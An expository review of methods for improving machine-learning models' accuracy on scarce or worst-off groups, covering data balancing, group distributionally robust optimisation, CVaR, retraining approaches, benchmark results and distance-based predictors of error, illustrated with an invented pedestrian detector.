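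Incorrect labels are one possibility. Software extracted the labels from doctors' reports, and it could turn "no change from previous" into "no finding" for a patient who was still ill. Shortcuts are another possibility. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) examined the same two datasets and found that models did worse on patients who had a collapsed lung but no chest drain, the tube used to treat it, and on patients who had a drain but no collapsed lung. If drains are more common in one sex's images, relying on them as a shortcut could produce a gap that adding more women to the training data would not remove.

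Training a model on another group's data sometimes works better than training it on a group's own. In *Quantifying the Impact of Population Shift Across Age and Sex*, Čevora, Glocker and Bai (2024) trained models to outline organs in abdominal scans. In one dataset, a model trained only on men outlined women's left kidneys more accurately than a model trained only on women. The reverse did not hold in their other dataset, where training only on women reduced the overlap with the correct outline of men's kidneys by about 6%. They suggest that the men's scans were more useful because men's organs varied more in size. In the second dataset, the standard deviation of kidney volume was 80 millilitres for men and 69 for women. If they are right, the variety of examples can matter more than which group they come from.

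*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) compared the effects of scarcity and incorrect labels. It measured the gap between two groups in the true positive rate, the fraction of actual positives that a model identifies. In most of eight comparisons, removing the disadvantaged group from the training data did not significantly increase the gap. For a model that predicts high incomes, however, removing women increased the gap from 8 to 21 percentage points. Keeping the women but changing a fifth of their positive labels to negative also increased it to 21 points.

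Ceccon and colleagues conclude that adding a group's data can do harm if the labels are biased. After they changed a fifth of the labels, leaving the group out made the gap smaller in six of the eight comparisons. Most of these differences were smaller than the variation between runs, so the evidence for omitting a group is weak. The harm from biased labels is much clearer, since changing all of women's positive labels in the NIH X-rays raised the gap from 1 point to 48.

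### Why balancing can fail

Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, explain some of these failures by asking what causes what in the data. They study balancing that makes the label *Y* independent of another factor *Z*. For the crossing example, *Y* is whether a pedestrian is present and *Z* is whether there is a crossing. Balancing multiplies the frequency of each combination by

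P(*Y*)P(*Z*)/P(*Y*, *Z*).

If half the images contain a pedestrian, half contain a crossing, and 95% contain both or neither, then images of pedestrians at crossings make up 47.5% of the data, and their multiplier is 0.25/0.475 ≈ 0.53. Images of pedestrians away from crossings make up 2.5%, and their multiplier is 10. Once these multipliers are applied, a crossing on its own provides no information about whether a pedestrian is present.

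An image's features can be divided into those that show the pedestrian, *V*, and the rest, *R*. Schrouff and colleagues prove that balancing is enough if *V* is independent of *Z* once *Y* is known, and *R* is independent of both *Y* and *V* once *Z* is known. The first condition means that a crossing does not change how a pedestrian looks, and the second means that the background depends only on whether there is a crossing. These conditions guarantee success with unlimited data, but balancing can sometimes work without them.

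The researchers tested this on handwritten digits with a coloured strip that usually matched the label. Balancing the strip's colour raised worst-group accuracy from 38% to 84%. When they added a second shortcut, a green cross whose position was also related to the label, balancing only the strip's colour left worst-group accuracy at 56%. A pedestrian detector could have the same problem if most of its pedestrian images were taken in daylight, because balancing crossings would still leave daylight as a clue.

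In another version, the strip's colour depended on both the label and the other factor, and worst-group accuracy was 0% even after balancing. A pedestrian's posture can similarly depend on the crossing, since people often stand still at the kerb before they cross.

Balancing can also discard useful information when the input causes the label. For example, the text of a product review influences whether readers rate it as helpful, so selecting reviews by their helpfulness ratings also changes the mix of texts. In Schrouff and colleagues' experiment, balancing made accuracy more stable across different mixtures, but accuracy on the balanced data was about 57%, compared with 66% for a model trained and tested on data with only the labels balanced.

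They also balanced photographs of celebrities by hair colour and perceived gender. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 31% to 67%, while average accuracy was 84%. Pretraining on other images raised worst-group accuracy to 73%. Further tests suggested that the model was still using some other factor as a shortcut, so the scarcity of particular combinations was only part of the problem.

### Deciding whether scarcity is the cause

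The developers of the invented pedestrian detector could run the same kind of experiment. Suppose they raise the share of low-visibility images from 5% to 30% while keeping the training set the same size. If the error rate in low visibility falls from 30% to 12%, the low share was a cause of the high error rate. They should test several small shares, because accuracy often changes fastest at small shares. In the experiments of Alloula and colleagues, the slopes near 0% and 100% were about twice as steep as over the full range.

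If the error rate stays near 30%, the developers can check a sample of labels by hand. When 10% of the test labels are wrong, even a perfect detector appears to get 10% of the images wrong. Random mistakes in the training labels may partly cancel out, but a larger dataset does not correct a consistent mistake, such as annotators marking distant pedestrians in fog as absent.

If the labels are right, the images may be harder. The developers can ask people to find the pedestrians in the same images. If people succeed where the detector fails, the images contain the necessary information, and a larger model or more varied images might help. Errors may then fall slowly as data are added, so an experiment that only doubles the group's share could miss the benefit.

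If people also fail on these images, the camera may not have recorded enough information. Suppose a set of dense-fog images all look the same, but 30% of them contain a hidden pedestrian. A model is most accurate if it always answers "no pedestrian", and it will still be wrong 30% of the time, however many such images the developers collect. They would need another sensor, such as radar or a thermal camera, or a car that slows down when visibility is poor.

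## Experiments with training for the worst-off group

Developers can also keep the training data the same and change the objective that training minimises. If a small group's accuracy then rises, the old objective was partly responsible for the group's errors.

### Minimising the worst case

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) starts from a set 𝒬 of distributions that a model might meet in use, and solves

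min over *θ* of { max over *Q* in 𝒬 of E_Q[*ℓ*(*θ*; *x*, *y*)] },

where *ℓ*(*θ*; *x*, *y*) is the loss of a model with parameters *θ* on an input *x* with label *y*. For each *θ*, the inner maximum is the expected loss under the least favourable distribution in the set. DRO chooses the *θ* that makes this maximum as small as possible.

The effect of DRO depends on which distributions are in the set. If the set contains only the training distribution, DRO is the same as average-loss training. Including every distribution within some distance of the training data protects against many kinds of change, but Sagawa and colleagues warn that it can produce an overly pessimistic model, suited to mixtures of inputs that are unlikely to occur.

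Group DRO uses a narrower set, which consists of all mixtures of some named groups. The expected loss under a mixture is a weighted mean of the groups' losses. It can't exceed the largest of them, and a mixture that contains only the worst group reaches that value. The problem therefore becomes

min over *θ* of { max over *g* of *L*_g(*θ*) },

where *L*_g is the mean loss of group *g*. The groups' training shares no longer appear.

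The theory section described two pedestrian detectors. Detector A gets 2% of clear images and 30% of low-visibility images wrong, while detector B gets 3.5% and 12% wrong. Average-loss training selected A. Group DRO selects B because its worst-group loss is lower (12% rather than 30%), even if low-visibility images make up only 1% of the training set.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is an alternative for developers who don't know which group each example belongs to. It is the mean loss of the worst fraction *α* of the examples, or equivalently

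CVaR = max Σ *qᵢℓᵢ*, where the weights *qᵢ* add up to 1 and none exceeds 1/(*αn*).

With 10,000 images and *α* = 5%, no image can have a weight above 1/500, so the weighted loss is highest when the 500 images with the highest losses each have a weight of 1/500. CVaR is then the mean loss of those 500 images, and no group of at least 500 images can have a higher mean loss. Minimising CVaR therefore lowers an upper bound on the mean loss of every such group, including groups that nobody has defined.

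The ceiling can be far too high to be useful. If each error counts as a loss of 1, all 340 of detector A's errors fall among its worst 500 images, and its CVaR is 68%. Detector B makes about 392 errors, so its CVaR is about 78%, and choosing the detector with the lower CVaR means choosing A. In general, when every error counts the same and errors are rarer than *α*, CVaR is the average error divided by *α*, so it ranks models in the same order as the average does.

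CVaR makes a difference only if the loss reflects how wrong each answer is. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.1 on nine images and 2.0 on a tenth, while another has a loss of 0.3 on all ten. The first has the lower average loss (0.29 against 0.3), but the second has the lower CVaR at *α* = 10% (0.3 against 2.0).

### The group DRO algorithm

Computing every group's loss exactly would mean running the model on the whole training set after each small adjustment. The algorithm that Sagawa and colleagues introduced instead keeps a running weight for each group. The weights start out equal, and training repeats these steps:

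1. Pick a group at random and draw an example from it.
2. Compute the current model's loss *ℓ* on the example.
3. Multiply the group's weight by e^(*ηℓ*), where *η* is a small positive number.
4. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. Adjust the model's parameters to reduce the loss on the example, by a step proportional to the group's new weight.

Suppose there are two groups, clear and foggy, each with a weight of 0.5, and *η* = 0.1. If the first example is a foggy image with a loss of 1.2, the foggy group's weight rises to 0.5 × e^0.12 ≈ 0.564, which becomes 0.530 after dividing by the sum of the weights. A clear image with a loss of 0.05 then lowers it only to 0.529. Over thousands of steps, the foggy group gains weight until its loss is no longer higher than the clear group's.

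Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka (2022), in *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*, describe this as a game in which one player chooses parameters to lower the weighted loss and the other chooses weights to raise it. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), the worst-group loss of the parameters averaged over *T* steps approaches the best possible value, with an error proportional to 1/√*T*. Sagawa and colleagues' error bound also grows with the number of groups, *m*. Soma and colleagues reduce it by a factor of about √*m*, and prove that no algorithm can improve on the best of their versions by more than a constant factor. Neural networks don't have convex losses, so these guarantees don't cover them. The method added less than 5% to computing time in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments.

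Sometimes no fixed group weights chosen before training will produce the model with the lowest worst-group loss. For example, three models might have losses of (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6) in two groups. If the first group has weight *w* and the second has weight 1 − *w*, the models' weighted losses are 1 − *w*, *w* and 0.6. Either *w* or 1 − *w* is always 0.5 or less, so minimizing the weighted loss never selects the third model, although its worst-group loss is the lowest. This is a simplified version of a counterexample from Sagawa and colleagues. They also show that suitable weights exist for convex losses, but finding them requires solving the DRO problem.

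### Three test datasets

Most research on these methods uses the same few datasets, in each of which a shortcut predicts the label for most training examples.

| Dataset | Label | Shortcut | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land (1.2%) |
| CelebA | Blond or dark hair | Gender | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men (0.9%) |
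| MultiNLI | Whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither | Words such as "never" and "nobody" | 206,175 | 1,521 pairs in which a sentence with such a word follows from the first (0.7%) |

Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by combining photographs of birds with photographs of places, so that most waterbirds appear on water. CelebA is the celebrity photograph dataset from earlier sections. In MultiNLI, the people paid to write contradictory sentences often just negated the original sentence, so negation became a clue to contradiction. Each combination of label and shortcut is a group, which gives four groups in each image dataset and six in MultiNLI.

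### Networks that fit every training example

Sagawa and colleagues first fine-tuned pretrained networks until they got almost every training example right. Average-loss training gave high average accuracy on new examples (97.3% on Waterbirds, 94.8% on CelebA and 82.5% on MultiNLI) but much lower worst-group accuracy (60.0%, 41.1% and 65.7%). Group DRO left worst-group accuracy unchanged on CelebA and raised it only slightly on MultiNLI, to 66.4%. It raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 76.9%, although the researchers describe group DRO as failing in this setting.

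The likely cause is that a network with almost no loss on any training example changes little when the objective changes. The same effect makes reweighting ineffective in the theory section's theorem.

The researchers then kept the networks from fitting all the training data, either by raising the penalty on large parameters to 1,000 or 10,000 times its usual strength or by ending training early. The table shows worst-group accuracy on new examples.

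| Dataset and restriction | Average-loss training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA, early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

The differences in the table exaggerate the benefit on the image datasets, because the restrictions made average-loss training worse. A restricted network has to get some training examples wrong, and with average-loss training it gets the rare ones wrong. In a fairer comparison, the researchers chose the best settings for each method separately. Switching from average-loss training to worst-group training then raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 91.4% on Waterbirds, from 47.8% to 88.9% on CelebA and from 66.4% to 77.7% on MultiNLI. Average accuracy fell by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

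Both Waterbirds models learned from the same 56 waterbirds on land, so a shortage of examples can't by itself explain the 28-point gap between them, though it had some effect. Under the strong penalty, the group DRO model's accuracy on the smallest group was 15.4 points lower on new images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues added *C*/√*n*_g to each group's loss, where *n*_g is the group's size and *C* is a constant. This gives more weight in training to small groups, where the loss on training images is a less reliable guide to the loss on new ones. The change raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

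Fitting all the training data is less of a problem for models that generate text. Several next words are usually possible, so these models can't bring their training loss close to zero, and weighting the data differently still favours different solutions.

### Balancing and retraining the last layer

A simpler method is to draw training examples from every group equally often. In the same experiments, with the best settings, this achieved most of group DRO's improvement on Waterbirds and CelebA, with worst-group accuracies of 88.0% and 83.3%. On MultiNLI it gave 64.8%, slightly worse than average-loss training. Equal sampling fixes each group's weight in advance, regardless of how well the model performs on that group.

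Another method retrains only the network's last layer. As *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes it, developers train a network in the usual way, freeze everything up to its representation, and fit a new last layer to data in which the groups have equal weight. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) reports that last-layer retraining reached 90.2% on the worst group in Waterbirds and 80.7% in CelebA, against 62.6% and 47.7% for average-loss training. The representations must therefore have contained enough information about the birds and the hair, but the original last layer relied too heavily on the shortcut.

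*Change is Hard*, a comparison by Yang and colleagues across twelve datasets, found much smaller differences between group DRO and balancing. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, reproduce some of its worst-group results, including those for MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs.

| Dataset | Average-loss training | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
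|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 77.7% | 78.6% |
| CelebA | 62.6% | 87.4% | 89.0% |
| MetaShift | 82.6% | 85.6% | 85.6% |

Group DRO's 78.6% on Waterbirds is about 13 points below what Sagawa and colleagues reported for the same method and dataset. How researchers set up and tune an experiment can evidently matter more than which of these methods they choose. Park and colleagues report 91.2% on Waterbirds for a method that adds to the worst-group loss a penalty that discourages the last layer from using differences between backgrounds. But they took the 90.3% for the closest competing method from another paper, so a lead of less than a point is weak evidence that their method is better.

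### Training without group labels

Labelling every training example with its group can be expensive. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) avoid this by training two models. They train the first to minimise average loss, stopping before it can memorise the training set. They then train the second with extra weight on the training examples that the first got wrong. The table compares worst-group accuracies on datasets including CivilComments, a set of online comments in which models can use mentions of particular identities as a shortcut for predicting toxicity.

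| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| CVaR | 75.9% | 64.4% | 68.0% | 60.5% |
| Training twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO, with group labels | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

Training twice closed about three-quarters of the gap in worst-group accuracy between average-loss training and group DRO. In the Waterbirds dataset, waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the training images, but the first model misclassified 87.5% of them, and they account for 19.1% of its errors. Which images are chosen from each group hardly matters, since worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points when Liu and colleagues replaced each error with a random image from the same group.

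CVaR also puts extra weight on examples with high losses, but it recalculates which ones throughout training. On Waterbirds, the share of waterbirds on land among the highest-loss images varied between 1% and 10%, and at some points CVaR gave extra weight to only a fifth of the waterbirds on land. Liu and colleagues then made the train-twice method more like CVaR by updating its list of errors while the second model trained. Worst-group accuracy was 88.6% when they updated the list every 50 passes through the data and 77.1% when they updated it every 10.

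These methods still need some group labels. Developers have to choose settings such as the length of the first training run, and Liu and colleagues chose them by measuring worst-group accuracy on a separate validation set with known groups. When they used average accuracy instead, the worst-group accuracy of training twice fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA, below the results for average-loss training in the table. With only 119 labelled images in the validation set, training twice still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds, but it fell to 76.0% with half as many.

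Developers also have to know which shortcut to look for. A developer who has never thought of backgrounds as a problem won't label them in the validation set. The next section covers ways to discover unlabelled groups.

### Changes inside the small group

Group DRO assumes that each group's training examples resemble those the model meets in use. This assumption fails in the introduction's example, where training images show light haze but drivers meet dense fog. Jo and colleagues tested this kind of change on CelebA by training only on blond men without glasses and testing on blond men with glasses. Worst-group accuracy with group DRO fell from 89.3% on the original dataset to 59.8%. With last-layer retraining, it fell from 80.7% to 50.3%.

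They propose a version of group DRO that also prepares the model for changes within groups. Before each adjustment, the algorithm moves the example's representation a short way in the direction that most increases the loss, then trains on the altered representation. The maximum distance is *ε*/√*n*_g, so representations from a group with a hundredth as many examples as another can move ten times as far. This version reached 72.1% on the men with glasses, 12 points above ordinary group DRO but 18 points below its own result on the original dataset.

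Jo and colleagues ran the same test on Waterbirds. They trained with ducks, geese and similar birds as the only waterbirds on land, then tested on seabirds. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy unexpectedly rose, from 90.6% on the original split to 91.7%, because the original labels wrongly count three species of landbird as waterbirds. With the labels corrected, group DRO scored 94.1% on the original split, so the switch to seabirds did lower accuracy. The mislabeling also means that some of the errors researchers had been trying to remove from this benchmark since 2019 were correct predictions.

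### Inferred groups and models for tables

Newer methods try to infer groups as training proceeds. Wang and colleagues compute the average representation for each label, then measure how much closer each example is to its own label's average than to the other label's. They split the training set at the median of this difference and penalise differences in loss between the halves. They then retrain the last layer of several saved versions of the network and keep the best. Across Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy averaged 87.0%, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same access to group labels, though the earlier figures come from other papers with different training set-ups.

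Their matched experiments suggest that last-layer retraining accounts for much of the improvement in worst-group accuracy. Splitting the examples with the network in training, rather than with a separate frozen one, raised that accuracy from 69.0% to 78.9% before the last layer was replaced. Afterwards the two versions scored 90.3% and 90.6%, a difference well within the variation between runs.

Kim and colleagues apply group DRO to TabPFN, the tabular model whose accuracy on scarce groups they measured in the introduction's simulation. TabPFN compares a new row with labelled rows, gives each labelled row a weight, and predicts the label with the largest total weight. In the simulation, it typically placed 97% of the weight on rows from the new row's own group when that was a majority group, but only 23% when it was a minority group.

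To change this, Kim and colleagues clustered the model's representations, treated the clusters as groups, and trained 8,320 parameters, about 0.016% of the total. The share of a typical minority row's weight placed on its own group rose to 56%. On five real datasets, average worst-group accuracy rose from 47.9% to 72.6%, and mean accuracy across groups rose from 73.8% to 79.3%. When they trained the same parameters to minimise average loss instead, worst-group accuracy was 47.3%, so nearly all the improvement came from the objective. Unlike Liu and colleagues, they chose their settings without group labels.

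When tested on predicting incomes from US census data, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 59.9% to 70.4% in Arizona and from 63.5% to 71.9% in Michigan, but lowered it from 77.0% to 70.9% in Massachusetts. Perhaps the clusters in Massachusetts did not match the groups in the test, and the model lost accuracy because training favored groups that did not need help.

### Language models

DoReMi (Sang Michael Xie and colleagues, 2023) uses group DRO to decide how much text to take from each source, such as Wikipedia or books. It trains a small language model with each source as a group, then uses the average group weights as the data mixture for a larger model. *Rethinking Data Mixing from the Perspective of Large Language Models* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared DoReMi with other methods on small GPT-2 models. Average accuracy on nine tests was 35.4% for the uniform baseline,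 36.5% for DoReMi, and 37.9% for the paper's own method, which regroups the text during training according to how each passage would change the model.

Those are averages over tests, so they don't show whether any small group of users benefited. The choice of groups also limits what such a method can do. If conversational African American Language is scarce within every source, increasing one source's share will hardly help its speakers. Xu and colleagues also cite evidence that the best mixture for a small model may not suit a larger one, which is a problem for any method that uses a small model to choose the mixture.

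*Robust Debias* (Gandhi, Singh and Hegde, 2026) applies DRO when fine-tuning BERT, a model that learns to fill in missing words. In a sentence about a doctor presenting research, such models tend to predict "his" more often than "her". The method infers groups of sentences from the model's representations, averages the largest losses in each group, and trains on the group with the highest average. Gandhi and colleagues report considerably less bias across several demographic categories, with little loss of performance. But they measure stereotyped predictions, and a model could become less stereotyped without becoming more accurate for the people concerned.

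Developers can use the same objective in preference training, where a model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. Suppose that 80% of people always prefer a brief answer and 20% a detailed one, and that nothing in the question reveals who is asking. If the model assigns probability *p* to a person preferring the brief answer, the loss is −log *p* for the majority and −log(1 − *p*) for the minority. Average-loss training sets *p* to 0.8, which gives the majority a loss of 0.22 and the minority a loss of 1.61. Group DRO sets *p* to 0.5, which gives both groups a loss of 0.69. This lowers the minority's loss but raises the majority's, and the model no longer favours either kind of answer.

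### Levelling down

One objection to training for equality is that a developer can achieve it by making the model worse for the better-off group. If every detector gets at least 12% of low-visibility images wrong, a rule requiring equal error rates means the detector must also get at least 12% of clear images wrong. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) notes that such rules often fail to improve a model for any group and can make it worse for all of them.

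Group DRO counts only the worst group's loss, so it doesn't require equal losses across groups. It ranks detector B, with errors of 3.5% and 12%, the same as a detector that gets 12% wrong in both conditions. Soma and colleagues mention a stricter rule, called lexicographic minimax fairness, that would break this tie in B's favour. It first minimises the worst group's loss, then the second-worst group's, and so on.

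That rule can still improve accuracy for one group by reducing it for another. Where low visibility is rare, choosing detector B over detector A increases total errors, and someone has to judge whether a fairer distribution of errors is worth the increase. Better training or more data could sometimes help both groups and avoid this tradeoff.

### Noisy labels and outcomes that are hard to predict

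A group can also have a high loss because its labels are unreliable. In a hypothetical dataset, annotators mislabel so many foggy images that even the best possible detector would disagree with 29% of the foggy labels, compared with 1.5% of the clear ones. Detector C disagrees with 30% of the foggy labels and 15% of the clear ones, and detector D with 31% and 2%. Group DRO selects C because its error on the worst group is one point lower, even though its error on clear images is 13 points higher.

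Hastings, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness*, explain the problem using squared error. If *h*₀(*X*) is the true average label for an input *X*, and *h*(*X*) is the model's prediction, then

E[(*h* − *Y*)²] = E[(*h* − *h*₀)²] + E[Var(*Y* | *X*)].

The last term is the noise in the labels, which no model can reduce. It doesn't matter when there is only one distribution, because it is the same for every model. But it can differ greatly between groups, so the group with the highest loss may simply be the one with the most noise.

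One solution, proposed by Alekh Agarwal and Tong Zhang in 2022, is to minimise the largest regret across groups. A group's regret is its loss minus the lowest loss that any available model could achieve on that group. Detector C has a regret of 1 point in fog and 13.5 in clear conditions, while D has regrets of 2 and 0.5. This rule selects D because its largest regret is 2, compared with 13.5 for C. However, developers have to train a separate model for each group to estimate the lowest achievable losses, which takes a lot of computation when there are many groups and is unreliable when a group has only 56 examples.

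Hastings and colleagues avoid training a separate model for each group by using a second function, *f*, that looks for patterns in the model's errors. For each group they maximise

E[2(*Y* − *h*)*f* − *f*²] = E[(*h* − *h*₀)²] − E[(*h*₀ − *h* − *f*)²]

over *f*, then choose the model *h* that makes the largest of these maxima as small as possible. The maximum is reached when *f* equals *h*₀ − *h*, which leaves only the distance between the model and the truth. Random noise has no pattern for *f* to find, so it drops out. On CelebA, they report results comparable to those of earlier methods in less time. Neither solution deals with consistent labelling mistakes, which become part of *h*₀.

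Methods without group labels are more exposed to this problem. An accurate model has a high loss on a mislabelled example, so CVaR and training twice both give such examples extra weight. If 2% of labels are wrong and *α* is 5%, mislabelled examples can make up two-fifths of those that CVaR counts. Soma and colleagues discuss a similar risk for group DRO when an automatic method produces a few outlier groups. They suggest capping each group's weight, so that training minimises the mean loss of the several worst groups instead of the loss of the single worst one.

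Even with perfect labels, outcomes are harder to predict for some groups than for others. In the Stanford hospital records that Pfohl and colleagues studied, 0.6% of patients aged 30 to 44 died in hospital, compared with 4.1% of those aged 75 to 89. A model that predicted only the group's death rate for each patient would have an average loss of about 0.04 for the younger group and 0.17 for the older one. Group DRO would therefore concentrate on the older patients even if the model had learned equally little about both groups. Pfohl and colleagues tried subtracting this baseline from each group's loss. This harmed predictions for younger patients less than other versions of DRO did, but the resulting model was no better than one trained on average loss.

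### Benchmarks and real records

Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI are unusually favourable to group DRO because researchers know the shortcut in advance, have named every group it affects, and use the same groups to train and test the model. In Waterbirds they also created the shortcut themselves. Real groups are more numerous and overlap. The standard test for CivilComments has 16 groups, which overlap because a comment can mention several identities. Liu and colleagues had to replace them with four simpler groups before they could run group DRO. However, Sagawa and colleagues found in supplementary experiments that group DRO could maintain high worst-group accuracy when the groups it trained on were imperfectly specified.

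Pfohl and colleagues trained models to predict deaths, long stays and readmissions from three databases of hospital records, the largest with 212,140 patients. They grouped patients by age, sex, and race or ethnicity. They compared average-loss training on all patients with training a separate model for each group, sampling groups equally, choosing settings by worst-group performance, and five versions of distributionally robust optimization (DRO). With few exceptions, none of the alternatives beat average-loss training. At Stanford, the average-loss model for deaths ranked patients by risk less accurately for men than for women, and DRO did not improve the ranking for either. When they grouped patients by age, DRO made predictions worse for younger patients.

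These groups may not have had the kind of strong shortcut or trade-off that DRO can correct. In the chest X-ray experiments from the previous section, changing the shares of women and men or of white and non-white patients also had almost no effect. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets were large, and that benefits might appear in smaller or more imbalanced ones. Black patients, the smallest racial or ethnic group in the Stanford records, numbered 8,189, or 3.9% of the total, whereas Waterbirds has 56 waterbirds on land. To improve predictions for a particular group, Pfohl and colleagues recommend that hospitals collect records from more of its patients or measure something new about each patient that helps predict the outcome.

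## Measurements inside models: distance from the training data, and error

Experiments with data mixtures and training objectives show why a group's accuracy rises or falls, but developers can't use them to predict which new images a trained detector will get wrong. Measurements inside the model can help make that prediction. If a network's representation of a new image is unlike its representations of the training images, the network has to extrapolate and is more likely to make a mistake.

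Researchers usually compare a model's internal representations rather than raw inputs, because shifting a photograph by a few pixels changes almost every pixel value but not what the photograph shows. Philipsen and Moeslund (2020) note in *Prediction Confidence from Neighbors* that later layers of a network represent higher-level concepts.

### Three ways to measure distance

Suppose the invented pedestrian detector represents each image with two numbers. Four training images of pedestrians have the representations (2, 1), (2, 3), (8, 1) and (8, 3). Their centre is (5, 2), and their standard deviation is 3 in the first number and 1 in the second.

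The simplest measure is the distance to the nearest training example. The Mahalanobis distance instead measures how far an input lies from the centre of a class, in units of the class's own spread:

√((*z* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*)),

where *z* is the input's representation, *μ* is the centre and *Σ* is the covariance matrix, which holds the spread in each direction and any correlations. The two numbers are uncorrelated here, so this is just √(((*z*₁ − 5)/3)² + (*z*₂ − 2)²). Local density adds up a contribution from every training example, which shrinks with its distance *d*. The table uses e^(−*d*²/2) for each contribution.

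| New image | Distance to centre | Mahalanobis distance | Distance to nearest example | Local density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, at (8, 2) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.21 |
| Q, at (5, 5) | 3 | 3 | 3.6 | 0.003 |
| R, at (5, 2) | 0 | 0 | 3.2 | 0.027 |

P and Q are equally far from the centre, but Q is more unusual because the training images vary little in the second number. R is at the centre, yet no training image is near it. The Mahalanobis distance does not reflect this gap because it is calculated as if the class were a single cloud, when the class may consist of two groups, such as near and distant pedestrians.

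*Understanding the Dependence of Perception Model Competency on Regions in an Image* (2024) lists Mahalanobis distance, nearest-neighbour distance and cosine similarity among the popular measures. Real representations contain many more than two numbers. The networks in *Mapping DNN Embedding Manifolds for Network Generalization Prediction* (O'Brien, Bukowski and colleagues, 2022) use 4,096 numbers.

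### Why distance should predict error

*Training Neural Networks to be Locally Adaptive* (2026) proves an inequality for models that predict a number. If *f*(*x*) is the prediction and *f*₀(*x*) is the truth, then in the simplest case

(*f*(*x*) − *f*₀(*x*))² ≤ 2*T* + 2*L*²*R*².

*T* is the model's mean squared error on the *k* nearest training examples, *R* is the distance to the farthest of them, and *L* is the sum of the fastest rates at which the prediction and the truth can change. If the model is perfect on those examples, *T* is zero and the largest possible error is proportional to *R*. This is only an upper bound, so a prediction for an input far from the training examples can still be right. The inequality also assumes that the truth changes gradually, but the correct label can switch from "no pedestrian" to "pedestrian" between two very similar images.

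Askanazi and Grinberg (2023), in *Distance-based Analysis of Machine Learning Prediction Reliability for Datasets in Materials Science*, tested the idea on twelve small datasets, seven from materials science and five on other subjects, such as bicycle rentals and forest fires. They combined an input's distances to all *N* known examples into

*D* = 1/(1/*d*₁ + 1/*d*₂ + … + 1/*d*_N),

which is small if many examples are close. Average error rose with *D* in eleven of the twelve datasets, though unevenly in about half of them. In the four examined most closely, *D* was only two to three times as large for the inputs with the largest errors as for the best-predicted ones. In four datasets the relationship was weak or absent until the researchers removed correlations between the features and weighted them by importance.

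The exception was forest fires, probably because the recorded features leave out much of what determines how large an area burns. Askanazi and Grinberg suggest using such results to diagnose why a model's errors are high. If the errors occur where examples are sparse, developers need more examples there, but if they occur even where examples are plentiful, developers need better features or a more flexible model.

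Philipsen and Moeslund, who work on automating slaughterhouses, found a similar trend in a neural network that compresses and reconstructs three-dimensional scans. Reconstruction error rose with a scan's distance from the nearest training scan. They propose setting a threshold beyond which the machine asks a person for help with a scan, and adding those scans to the training set.

### The bound of Ji and colleagues

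Ji and colleagues derived a measure of density from the way many neural networks compute. These networks contain units that pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, so for any input, each unit is either on or off. All inputs that produce the same on/off pattern form one region, in which the network computes a single linear function.

Counting the network's mistakes on the training examples in a region gives a useful estimate of the error there only if the region contains enough examples. If region *i* contains *N*ᵢ training examples, then by a standard result the true error is unlikely to exceed the estimate by more than a margin proportional to 1/√*N*ᵢ. A deep network has so many regions that most test inputs fall in ones with no training examples, where the margin is infinite.

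Ji and colleagues therefore let nearby regions count as well. The weight *k*(*i*, *j*) between two regions falls as the number of units that differ between their patterns increases. The density of region *i* is

*P*ᵢ = Σⱼ *N*ⱼ *k*(*i*, *j*) / *C*,

where *C* is a constant that makes the densities of all regions add up to 1. With probability greater than 1 − *δ*,

expected error near region *i* ≤ training error near region *i* + (1/*P*ᵢ) × √(log(2/*δ*)/(2*N*)),

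where *N* is the size of the training set and "near" means a weighted average over surrounding regions. In words, a prediction is more trustworthy if the network gets the surrounding training examples right and there are many of them. Halving the density doubles the last term.

For example, a network has three units and ten training examples, eight with the pattern on-on-off and two with off-off-off. Each training example has weight e^(−*d*²/2), where *d* is the number of units that differ between its pattern and the new input's. Two new inputs have the patterns on-on-on and off-off-on, whose regions contain no training examples. The density of on-on-on is proportional to 8 × 0.607 + 2 × 0.011 = 4.87, and that of off-off-on to 8 × 0.011 + 2 × 0.607 = 1.30. The last term of the bound is therefore 3.7 times as large for the second input.

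The density of training data around a group of images depends partly on the group's share of the training set. If low-visibility images make up 5% of the set, lie far from the clear images in representation space and are equally spread out, the density around them is one-nineteenth of that around the clear images. If the two groups overlap, as in the latent separation experiments, the clear images raise the density around the low-visibility ones, so the small share matters less.

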